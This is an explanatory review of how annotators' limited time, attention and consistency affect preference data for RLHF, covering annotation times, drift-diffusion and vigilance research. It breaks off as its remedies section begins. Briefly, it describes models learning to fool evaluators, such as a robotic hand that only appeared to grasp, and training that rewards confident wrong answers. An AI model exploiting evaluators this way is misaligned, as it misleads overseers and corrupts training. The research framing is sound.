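# Human cognitive limits in preference feedback for language models

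## Preference feedback and the annotator's task

Preference feedback is information about which of several outputs from a language model people consider better. To collect it, developers show an annotator, who is usually paid, two or more answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Each choice is called a preference comparison. Developers then use these comparisons to train the model further, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat among the models trained this way.

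Developers rely on comparisons because nobody has managed to write down a formula for a good answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert says that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Comparing answers can still be hard. Annotators read slowly, lose concentration and overlook details, so some of their comparisons are wrong, and the data doesn't show which ones.

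### From a comparison to a trained model

RLHF starts from a base model, which has already learned to predict text from the web and other sources. Casper and colleagues divide the rest of the process into three steps, which developers usually repeat several times. First, the developers sample outputs from the model and annotators compare them. Second, the developers train a separate model, called the reward model, to score outputs so that the ones annotators preferred tend to score higher. Third, the developers use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score, to adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its outputs highly. They normally add a penalty for drifting far from the base model, because without one the language model often learns to produce nonsense that scores highly.

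The third step requires scores for far more outputs than people could read, so the reward model scores them instead. It extrapolates every score from the comparisons that annotators made.

The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for ranking things from pairwise contests, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives as the common way to model such data. Write r(A) for the score of output A. Then:

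P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives about 0.73, so A should win roughly 73 comparisons in 100. A gap of 3 gives 0.95, and equal scores give 0.5. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73.

To fit the reward model, developers start with the choices and look for scores that make those choices as probable as possible. In the example, a choice of A pushes the two scores apart a little, because the formula already gave A the higher probability. A choice of B pulls them together almost three times as strongly, whether B was really better or the annotator misread A.

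The formula does allow for mistakes, though only of a certain kind. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, write it with an extra factor β, which stands for how reliably choices follow the reward:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

With a gap of 1, a β of 3 gives a probability of 0.95, while a β of 0.2 gives 0.55, barely better than a coin toss. Developers typically use the same β for every annotator and every comparison. This treats wrong choices as random error, which is as likely to favour one output as the other and so averages out over many labels. Horter and colleagues object that people also make systematic errors, where many annotators err in the same direction and more labels do not help. They cite psychological research in which time pressure made biased judgements more likely. They propose lowering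 β wherever a language model flags a choice as possibly biased. They tested this on labels they simulated, in which the biased answer won three times out of four by default, so their results provide little evidence of how often real annotators fall into such biases.

A comparison also records very little. Lambert describes a common five-point scale, which runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale without ties, used in some early work. In that early work, as in other projects, developers reduced the answer to A or B before training the reward model. Casper and colleagues illustrate the loss of information with a hypothetical case. Annotators always correctly value one type of output at 1. They value another type at 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook its merit and value it at 0. The first type wins most comparisons, although the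 second averages 4 even by the annotators' faulty estimates.

### What a single comparison involves

An annotator's interface can look simple. In an early Anthropic interface that Lambert reproduces, the annotator chats with a model, sees two candidate replies and picks one, and can also add notes and rate the whole conversation. But the annotator also works from an instruction document, often long, in which the developer and the data vendor set out priorities and corner cases.

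Suppose the prompt asks for a short Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers, with an explanation. Answer A is neatly laid out, explains itself at length, and returns the middle element of the sorted list. Answer B is terse. It handles lists of even length properly, by averaging the two middle numbers, but its explanation claims that sorting always takes time proportional to the length of the list, which is false. A conscientious annotator has to do roughly the following:

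1. Read the prompt and work out what it asks for, including what it leaves unsaid (the function should work on any list of numbers).
2. Read both answers in full, keeping the first in mind while reading the second.
3. Check the claims and run the code, preferably on awkward inputs such as a list of four numbers.
4. Weigh the faults: A's code fails on every list of even length unless the two middle numbers happen to be equal, while B's code works and its explanation contains a false remark.
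5. Decide, and record the decision on the scale provided.

Only the fifth step appears in the data. An annotator who skipped the third might well choose A for its layout, and that choice would look the same as one made after ten minutes of testing. The chosen output may not be a good answer because, as Lambert notes, it is only better than the alternatives shown, and sometimes all the outputs are wrong.

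Annotators are limited in their speed, sustained attention and ability to check details. Reading and checking take time, and an annotator under pressure to finish will cut the checking. They must also stay attentive as they repeat the task for each new pair. Even then, people miss errors in text that they have read and are able to understand. Answer A's fault is easy to miss because the code looks right until the reader thinks of a list with an even number of entries.

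### How the limits fit into a wider set of problems

Casper and colleagues list four reasons why well-meaning people give poor feedback. They call a problem tractable if better RLHF practice could solve it, and fundamental if solving it would require a method that is no longer RLHF.

The first problem Casper and colleagues describe is simple mistakes from limited time, attention or care, which they consider tractable. They cite causes including boredom, fading attention, time constraints and the strain of the work. Payment per item also encourages annotators to cut corners, and some use a chatbot to do the job. These mistakes are not always random. In one of Casper and colleagues' examples, asking annotators to pick text that satisfies certain constraints can lead them to favour evasive or empty answers.

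The second reason, also tractable, is that annotators may not see everything they need. In one experiment, people judged a robotic hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked to them the same as reaching for it. Casper and colleagues add that too little time or attention can have the same effect even when all the information is available. An annotator who skims a paragraph, for example, may miss information they need.

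They class the other two as fundamental. One is that some tasks are too hard for people to judge well, even with full information and plenty of time. The other is that annotators can be misled. The reward model learns from their approval, so training favours whatever wins it, including a confident tone in a wrong answer. Unlike an ordinary slip, this problem is made worse by the training itself, which pushes the language model towards outputs that exploit the annotator's weaknesses.

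The line between simple mistakes and tasks that are too hard is blurry, and Casper and colleagues themselves call the distinction soft. As evidence for the "too hard" category, they cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people judging summaries missed over half of the critical errors, although they had unlimited time. Comparing a summary with its source passage does not obviously require rare knowledge, so the result looks at least as much like a failure to check details as a sign that the task was too hard. If so, extra time alone will not fix the problem. Casper and colleagues class simple mistakes as tractable, while accepting that nobody can eliminate them entirely.

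### Cognitive limits, missing expertise and disagreement

Poor or conflicting labels also have other sources, which call for different remedies. In the median function example again, a programmer who knows what a median is but overlooks the even-length case late in the day has run into a cognitive limit, and will see the fault at once if someone points to the line. Someone who has never programmed lacks expertise, and may not find the fault even with a free afternoon to study the two answers. Pointing to the line won't help them either without a good deal of teaching. In both cases there is a right answer, so researchers can measure accuracy against a reference label, which is the answer they treat as correct and usually comes from experts, untimed checking or tests.

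Real disagreement can remain even when annotators read both replies carefully and understand them fully. Suppose a user asks for comments on their first short story, and one reply is blunt while the other is gentle. Two annotators may choose differently because one values candour more and the other values encouragement more. That choice has no reference label, and more time or better tools will not produce one.

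It is hard to tell from the labels alone why annotators disagree. Casper and colleagues report that in three studies of language-model feedback, annotators agreed with one another, or with researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. They read these figures as a sign of how much people's preferences differ. Some of the disagreement could equally come from slips, and an agreement rate cannot show how much.

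Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add two more possibilities. An annotator may have no settled opinion and answer only because the task requires it. Annotators may also interpret the question differently, so that "helpful" means informative to one, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. The researchers mainly test for consistency, because someone with a real preference should respond in much the same way when asked an equivalent question again. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, so the inconsistency had not simply averaged out. Opinions about harm are often unsettled, however, so this figure should not carry over directly to comparisons of code or factual answers. A consistency test also cannot detect a cognitive limit that makes an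 annotator overlook the same flaw every time.

### Human judgement as a bottleneck

One sense in which human feedback is a bottleneck is that developers can get only a limited number of judgements. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* describes large, high-quality sets of comparisons as expensive and slow to collect. According to Lambert, a smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000 and might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, with a larger share of the early batches wasted because of quality problems. Developers cannot easily stockpile comparisons, because they work best when they concern outputs from the current family of models. For mathematics and coding, developers have to book annotators weeks ahead.

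The other limit is on the quality of each judgement. Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book, states as a rule that the preferences a model learns from limit how good its behaviour can be. This is slightly too strong for random errors, which average out over enough labels, but it fairly describes systematic ones. The two limits also conflict, because a developer with a fixed budget can buy many quick judgements or fewer careful ones. Casper and colleagues consider some tradeoff of this kind unavoidable. In their example, including long conversations makes feedback less efficient or lowers its quality, but leaving them out makes RLHF less effective at shaping how models behave in them.

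Developers still use human preference data, although outsiders cannot tell how much of it goes into any given model. Lambert (2026) reports that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular language models. Companies also collect comparisons from ordinary users, for instance by showing two replies side by side in ChatGPT. Some applications use these comparisons for training, others only for evaluation. The largest recent open datasets of human preferences are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference.

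Much preference feedback no longer comes from human annotators. Many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use AI raters, which are models that judge outputs in place of a person or alongside one. Lambert says that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models. Where software can check an answer, such as a mathematical result or a text in which every sentence must start with the letter g, developers can build preference pairs without asking anyone. People now also spend much of their effort on writing prompts and on tasks at the limit of what models can do. The comparisons that still need a person are therefore likely to include many with no quick check, where the annotator has to find the faults by reading.

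## How long it takes to judge an output

An annotator may need half a minute to judge a translated paragraph and nearly two hours to judge a professional report, and developers pay for all that time.

### Measured times

The shortest published times are for outputs of a sentence or a paragraph. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), people marked errors in machine translations, and the median paragraph took 29 seconds with one marking scheme and 38 seconds with another. Annotators in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) took an average of 61.5 seconds to compare summaries that were one or two sentences long. Crowdworkers in *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) took 129.1 seconds to mark the errors in one text.

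Long answers take several minutes to compare. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to compare two long answers to a deliberately hard question about a document, such as a news article or a research paper. Choosing the one they preferred took 419 seconds, about seven minutes. When annotators also highlighted the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons, it took only slightly longer, at 455 seconds. This suggests that annotators spent most of the seven minutes reading and weighing the answers, and very little of it recording their choice. Even with this much time, agreement between annotators was only moderate, at 0.47 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement.

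Experts can take over an hour to compare outputs. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three experienced engineers compared pairs of plans and code for testing AI agents, and took an average of 68 minutes per case to judge five qualities. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on work from 44 occupations, experts from each occupation read the original request and its reference files, then ranked unlabelled work products. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and 109 minutes when the expert was grading that task for the first time. Two experts agreed 71% of the time. They also considered style and format, so some of the disagreement probably comes from taste.

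These figures are not strictly comparable because researchers handle annotators' breaks differently. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, for example, excludes times under 20 seconds or over seven minutes, which removes long breaks but may also remove the hardest items. People also work at different speeds. In *Native Design Bias* (2024), native English speakers took 2.07 minutes per example and other annotators took 3.27, so a time limit that suits native speakers would be too short for many others.

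### Why longer work takes longer to check

Judging an output takes time partly because the grader has to read it. At 240 words a minute, two 300-word replies take two and a half minutes to read once, and two 3,000-word reports take 25 minutes. Long pieces of work also have parts that depend on one another. *DeepFinance* (2026), a test of AI agents on investment analysis, includes tasks that can take an analyst 20 to 30 hours or more. If one input changes, every calculation that depends on it has to change too. Graders can't confirm this from the final figure alone, so they also examine the agent's sources, intermediate calculations and revisions.

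*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models the human effort in routine work that no software can check as roughly c × E, where E is the size of the task and c is the effort of reviewing one unit of it. The formula is assumed rather than measured, but two of the measured times fit it fairly well. Comparing short summaries took annotators about 31% as long as writing one. In *GDPval*, a first review took about 27% as long as the task, which took an expert 404 minutes on average. Two data points from such different tasks are weak evidence for a general rule, but they show that judging work can take much less time than doing it and still take nearly two hours.

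Those 404 minutes are close to a full working day, and models now often finish tasks of that length. Patwardhan and colleagues worked out how much time this saves an expert who still has to check the result. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than a person, in some four and a half minutes, and graders preferred it to the human version 39% of the time. Suppose an expert reviews every output and redoes the other 61% from scratch. The average time per task is then:

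4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The expert's time falls from 404 minutes to 360, so a 90-fold gain in production speed shrinks to a gain of about 12%. Patwardhan and colleagues note that reviews should get faster as the expert gets used to the task, so the 12% figure probably understates the saving.

Long projects can be quick to judge when most of the outputs are bad. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on freelance projects that had taken people 28.9 hours on average. Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on one kind of judgement, with a limit of 20, and 17.4 minutes on another, with a limit of 30. That is 1% or less of the time the work took, yet they agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. The best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of projects, so evaluators could usually stop at the first serious fault. Confirming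 that work is good takes longer, because the annotator has to keep looking until they are satisfied that nothing is wrong. Checking should therefore get slower as models improve, even if the outputs stay the same length.

When judging an output takes a long time, people may check less. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), an essay on research done with AI agents, argues that errors will mostly get through when a tired or trusting researcher barely reads a plausible output. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that companies have a growing incentive to use unverified work, because cheaper computing lowers the cost of producing work while the cost of checking it depends on scarce experts. Neither paper measures these effects, but a developer who buys preference comparisons faces the same incentive.

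### The labour budget

Suppose a developer wants 100,000 comparisons. At 2 minutes each they take about 3,300 hours, which is less than two years of full-time work for one person. At 50 minutes each, the median for code review in one experiment on model-written critiques, they take about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work. Put the other way round, the 3,300 hours that buy 100,000 quick comparisons buy only 4,000 of the slow ones. The measured times give a similar spread:

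| Task | Time per item | Hours for 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing short summaries (*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*) | 61.5 seconds | 1,700 |
| Comparing long answers about a document (CH-Wang and colleagues) | 419 seconds | 11,600 |
| Comparing plans and code for testing agents (*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*) | 68 minutes | 113,000 |
| Reviewing professional work for the first time (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 109 minutes | 182,000 |

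The gap in cost is wider than the gap in hours, because slow comparisons usually need better-paid people. US data workers reported a median wage of $15 an hour in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. At that wage, 3,300 hours cost about $50,000. Specialists such as coders, lawyers and bankers who train AI through online brokers can earn $150 an hour or more, according to Bianet's news report *Humans in the machine* (2026). At $150, 83,000 hours cost about $12.5 million. Neither total includes the broker's margin or the pay of a second annotator to check the first.

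### Time limits and pay

AWU-CWA, a union of technology workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 US data workers and conducted 15 interviews for their report. Among workers who get an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to complete the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks without adequate training, and extra time may not make up for the missing expertise. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available.

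The survey is small, and a union that campaigns on working conditions helped to run it. It covers data work in general, including rating search results, and records how workers felt about the time limits, not how many wrong labels the limits caused. Even so, its results make it hard to assume that annotators take as long as a judgement needs.

Paying per item pressures annotators to work quickly, even without a time limit. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, crowdsourced annotation cost about $500 per 1,000 outputs. At 129.1 seconds each, this comes to about $14 an hour before any platform fees. At a fixed rate of 50 cents per output, a worker who halved the time would double their hourly earnings. Casper and colleagues describe this incentive to cut corners. Researchers also set time limits; Wen and colleagues, for example, gave people 3 or 10 minutes per item, depending on the task.

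### How haste affects accuracy

Psychologists often describe the trade-off between speed and accuracy with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person choosing between two options collects small, noisy pieces of evidence and keeps a running total. The total starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a rate v, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person decides when the total reaches a boundary, which is +a for the better option and −a for the worse one. A large v means that one option is clearly better, and a large a means that the person is cautious. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the standard results for noise of unit size:

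accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The units of time are arbitrary, so only the ratios matter. With v = 1:

| Boundary a | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.93 |

Raising *a* from 0.5 to 1 multiplies judgment time by 3.3 and adds 15 percentage points of accuracy. Raising it from 1 to 2 multiplies the time by another 2.5 and adds 10 points.

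Harder comparisons take much longer to judge with the same accuracy. If the difference between two answers is only a quarter as clear (v = 0.25), an annotator needs a boundary of 4 to reach 88% accuracy again, and the mean decision time rises to 12.2, 16 times as long as before. An annotator who keeps the boundary at 1 takes only slightly longer than on the easy pair but is right just 62% of the time.

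The accuracy formula is the Bradley-Terry model again, where v is the gap in reward and 2a takes the place of β, which sets how reliably choices follow the reward. Hurried annotators have a lower β. A developer who uses a single β for everyone implicitly assumes that all annotators are equally cautious on every item.

The model can also be used to compare, roughly, one careful judgement with several quick ones. Three independent judgements at 73% accuracy give the right majority verdict about 82% of the time and take 0.69 units in total, while one judgement at 88% accuracy takes 0.76. The careful judgement is therefore more accurate for only slightly more time, and its advantage grows once reading is included, because three annotators must each read everything. This applies only to repeated labels on the same pair, and a developer may still learn more from spreading quick labels over many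 different pairs.

There are good reasons to doubt that the model describes judgments that take several minutes of reading. Researchers have mostly applied it to simple choices, such as between foods or between money now and more money later. They usually add a fixed delay for taking in the question, and Li and colleagues assume this delay is the same for every question. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, note that in language tasks the delay may depend on the text. For two long answers, it could easily make up most of the total response time.

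Evidence also doesn't arrive at a steady rate. Someone comparing the two median functions from the previous section may learn almost nothing for five minutes, then try a list of four numbers and know the answer at once. The early evidence may also favour the wrong answer. If the annotator looks only at layout, v is negative, and the same formula gives 27% accuracy with a boundary of 0.5 and 12% with a boundary of 1. Thinking for longer about the same misleading features makes the annotator wrong more often, so extra time helps only if they use it to check something else.

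### Response time as a training signal

If the model holds, the time a choice takes carries information that the choice alone does not. With a boundary of 1, people pick the better answer 98% of the time for a pair with v = 2 and 99.8% of the time for a pair with v = 3, so it takes a great many choices to tell the two pairs apart. But decisions on the second pair are about 30% faster. Several groups have tried to use response times to learn how strong a preference is, without asking annotators to do anything more.

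Li and colleagues added decision times to an algorithm that tries to identify a person's favourite option by asking either-or questions within a fixed time. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of real people's choices, then ran the algorithm in simulation. On all three datasets, it made fewer mistakes with decision times than with choices alone, and the gain came mainly from strong preferences. Sawarni and colleagues extended the idea to neural-network reward models and got lower errors on a dataset of AI-generated images, although they simulated both the choices and the times. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model in a theoretical argument that response times let a reward model adapt to new kinds of annotators where choices alone cannot. All this work shows how useful response times would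 be if people behaved as the drift-diffusion model assumes.

Two groups have tested real response times, with mixed results. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, tried to recover the average preference of a group whose members want different things. They used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the group's average, their method, which used response times as well as choices, reached about 0.998, while a method that used only choices levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The gain is small, and choosing between two sums of money involves almost no reading.

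In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) tested response times as a measure of how strongly annotators prefer one language model output over another. Their method ranks each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give bigger score gaps to the faster ones. With simulated times, it matched ordinary training while using 61–83% of the data. Real response times from MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, were not a useful signal. They suggest this may be because annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference and give reasons, which added to the recorded times. Agreement among the four annotators who judged each pair was a much better sign of strength, and using it raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. However, it requires four judgements per pair, whereas recording response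 times takes almost no extra effort.

Echenique and colleagues say that standard datasets for language models do not yet include response times, and urge developers to start recording them. MultiPref does include them, but the result there suggests that total time alone may not be enough. Annotators may choose quickly because the difference is obvious or because they barely read the answers, and slowly because the choice is close, they are checking carefully, or they were interrupted. Kaufmann and colleagues' method would treat a careless fast choice as a strong preference and give it extra influence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that attention varies in crowdsourced work, and suggest using eye-tracking to filter out unreliable responses.

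## Attention over a working session

An annotator who judges answers for hours may read the last ones less carefully than the first. Psychologists have studied this kind of decline since the Second World War, mostly in people who watch a display for rare signals. Hardly anyone has measured it in people comparing language model outputs, so most claims about tired annotators rely on evidence from other kinds of work.

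### The vigilance decrement

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, in which people watched a hand move around a blank clock face in regular steps and responded whenever it made a double jump. According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, the hand normally moved one second at a time and made a double jump about 12 times every half-hour, which means that fewer than one movement in a hundred was a signal.

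In results Mackworth published in 1948, accuracy over a two-hour watch fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on the work of tank crews. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, the full decline occurred within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. These curves describe groups, however. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that one person's attention often doesn't follow such a smooth curve, and that some studies find no decline at all.

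Researchers disagree about why attention declines over a session. Overload theories hold that watching for a rare signal is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource faster than the person can restore it. Several experiments support this view, having found a steeper decline when the task was more demanding. Underload theories hold that the work is too dull, so the mind wanders. As evidence, people report more off-task thoughts as a session goes on, and they sometimes do better when the task is more varied or when they have a second task to do. Overload theories imply that annotators need easier work, while underload theories imply that they need more interesting work.

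Both theories may be partly right. Hemmerich and colleagues describe an experiment in which attention declined under low and high mental load but held up under moderate load, although this result does not always replicate. Other theories assume that the mental resource never runs out. In one, people keep weighing the task against other things they could be doing, and gradually put in less effort as the alternatives look better. This seems plausible for an annotator on their two-hundredth comparison of the day.

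### Ability and willingness to report an error

Someone who catches fewer errors may have become worse at seeing them or more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose an annotator reads answers one at a time and flags those that contain an error. The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed answers that the annotator flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound answers that they flag by mistake. Each flawed answer that gets through is a false approval. Two measures follow:

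sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity measures how well the annotator tells flawed answers from sound ones. The criterion measures how much evidence they want before they flag an answer.

An annotator who starts the day with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If the rates later fall to 50% and 2.3%, d′ is still 2 but c has risen to 1, so the annotator distinguishes the answers as well as before but is more cautious about flagging them. If the rates instead move to 69% and 31%, c stays at 0 but d′ falls to 1, so the annotator has become worse at distinguishing the answers.

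In vigilance experiments, false alarms usually fall along with hits, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* attributes much of the decrement to a stricter criterion. Sensitivity seems to fall mainly in very demanding tasks, where signals are faint, events come quickly or the person has to hold a lot in memory. More recent work broadly agrees. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one study that found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses of attention, and two follow-ups that confirmed the stricter criterion and the lapses but not the lower sensitivity. Comparing two long answers puts a heavy load on memory, so annotators could lose some sensitivity too, but they don't face a rapid stream of events.

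### When errors become rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with a laboratory task modelled on baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Vigilance researchers had similarly found that people detect a larger share of signals when more signals appear in a given period.

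As models improve, annotators who check their answers will meet fewer errors. Suppose an annotator has a constant d′ of 2, and a share p of the answers is flawed. If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, the annotator makes the fewest mistakes overall by setting the criterion at:

c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

For 1,000 answers, this gives:

| Flawed answers | Criterion c | Hit rate | Errors missed | False alarms | Overall accuracy |
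|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 84% | 79 | 79 | 84.1% |
| 100 | 1.10 | 46% | 54 | 16 | 93.0% |
| 20 | 1.95 | 17% | 17 | 2 | 98.2% |

The hit rate has dropped from 84% to 17%, although the annotator's eyesight and knowledge have not changed. Overall accuracy has risen, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would see an improvement. In the last row, an annotator who approved every answer without reading it would be 98.0% accurate.

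Real annotators probably adjust less than this ideal one. But a better model's remaining errors are likely to be harder to spot, which would lower d′ as well. Developers can also keep errors common by choosing prompts at the limit of the model's ability, as many now try to do.

Unlike someone flagging errors, an annotator comparing two answers has to pick one whether or not they find an error, so the recorded choice has no direct counterpart to the criterion for flagging. But an annotator who has found nothing wrong in the last thirty pairs may stop looking sooner on the next one, and will then choose based on other differences between the answers.

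### From clock faces to preference comparisons

Attention probably declines less in annotators than it did in Mackworth's participants. His participants had only a moment to notice a double jump of the clock hand, but an annotator can reread a false sentence. Annotators also usually set their own pace, which improves performance in vigilance tasks, and judging answers takes more thought than watching a clock. Hemmerich and colleagues reserve the word "vigilance" for watching for rare events and use "sustained attention" for continuous work on changing material, which describes annotation better.

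The psychologist Peter Hancock goes further and argues that laboratories create the decrement by forcing people to keep watch. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that drivers of automated cars and people doing surveillance work also get worse over time. They acknowledge that sensitivity did not fall over time among people inspecting mammograms for signs of cancer, and suggest that high stakes may help maintain attention. An annotator choosing between two chatbot replies rarely has such a strong reason to stay alert.

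Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that strain during the work shifts what annotators prefer, for instance towards replies that offer immediate emotional support. They concede that direct evidence from preference ranking "remains limited". Their evidence comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent and abusive material, and it shows psychological strain rather than wrong labels. They also note that preference datasets seldom record how long an annotator had been working or when they took a break.

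Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, found that assigning items according to annotators' mood and fatigue reduced errors in a simulation. The simulation assumed that fatigue makes annotators less accurate, so it cannot show whether this is true of real annotators.

### Low effort and inconsistent answers

Annotators can be inattentive from the start of a session. Survey researchers use the term satisficing for giving an acceptable answer without thinking the question through. An annotator might skim both outputs and pick the one that looks more complete, or always choose the one on the left. Showing the same pair again in the opposite order can reveal the second habit.

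In extreme cases, annotators stop trying to pick the better output. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, spoke to a contractor for several AI companies who either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. Deliberately picking the worst does more damage. If annotators are otherwise right 80% of the time, making 10% of the choices at random lowers overall accuracy to 77%, while reversing the judgement on that 10% lowers it to 74%.

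Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for people who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which one annotator's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. The researchers attributed 25 of the cases to people having no real preference, 14 to preferences made up on the spot, and only four to confusion or careless reading, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that just repeated the prompt.

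The harm verdicts that flipped for 18.6% of prompts come from the other dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often each person's ratings of similar prompts conflicted. On a 100-point scale, the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators therefore raised the average rating as well as flipping verdicts.

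Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention explains the inconsistencies in annotators' ratings. The inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items consistently, and they varied with the wording and type of content. One annotator rated two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0, although the requests differed only in phrasing.

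This does not rule out inattention. Someone can pass an attention check and then skim the next ten items, and a skimming reader would be especially likely to misjudge an unfamiliar technical phrase. Inattention could even produce part of the gap in harm ratings. Random ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 average 50, and nine of the 14 prompts in the researchers' detailed comparison had average ratings above that, so careless answers would lower most of the averages. The analysis also does not account for how long people had been working, so it cannot show whether they became less consistent as they tired. The flipped verdicts do not show which majority was right, because harm ratings have no reference label.

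### Handing the work to a chatbot

Some annotators save effort by asking a chatbot to do the job. Cox obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 people. All three said that reviewers, who check other contractors' work, are forbidden to use AI, and two said that people had lost their jobs for using it. One of the three admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. The interviews do not show how common the practice is.

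The best-known estimate of how many crowdworkers use language models comes from a 2023 study in which Veselovsky and colleagues asked 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. *Generated Data Fouls Human Datasets* explains that they trained a classifier to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's and also recorded the workers' keystrokes. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports their estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text. It also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, another recruitment platform, said they used such models for open-ended questions.

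A newer study by Prolific was more reassuring about chatbots completing online surveys, but it drew on participants with high approval ratings, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). The political scientist Sean Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outside researchers examine its detection tool.

None of these figures carries over directly to preference comparisons. Picking A or B takes much less effort than writing a summary, so raters have less reason to use a chatbot, but it could still save them the several minutes it takes to read two long answers. Chatbot use is also harder to detect in comparisons, because a click contains no prose to analyse. Cox reports that reviewers look for repetitive words, typical AI punctuation and unusually fast work, but only the speed would show up when a rater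 just picks an answer. Reviewers are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which one of the documents describes as unreliable.

When annotators secretly consult the same chatbot, they tend to repeat its mistakes, which can turn scattered human errors into systematic ones. They also tend to agree with one another more often, which a developer could mistake for better work. If annotators use chatbots openly, the developer can at least take this into account. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a project whose official procedure allowed annotators to consult search engines and leading chatbots when checking preference pairs.

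### Remedies

**Attention checks** are items with an obvious required response, such as an instruction to choose the left-hand answer. They catch people who are not reading at all, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that people who pass them can still contradict themselves.

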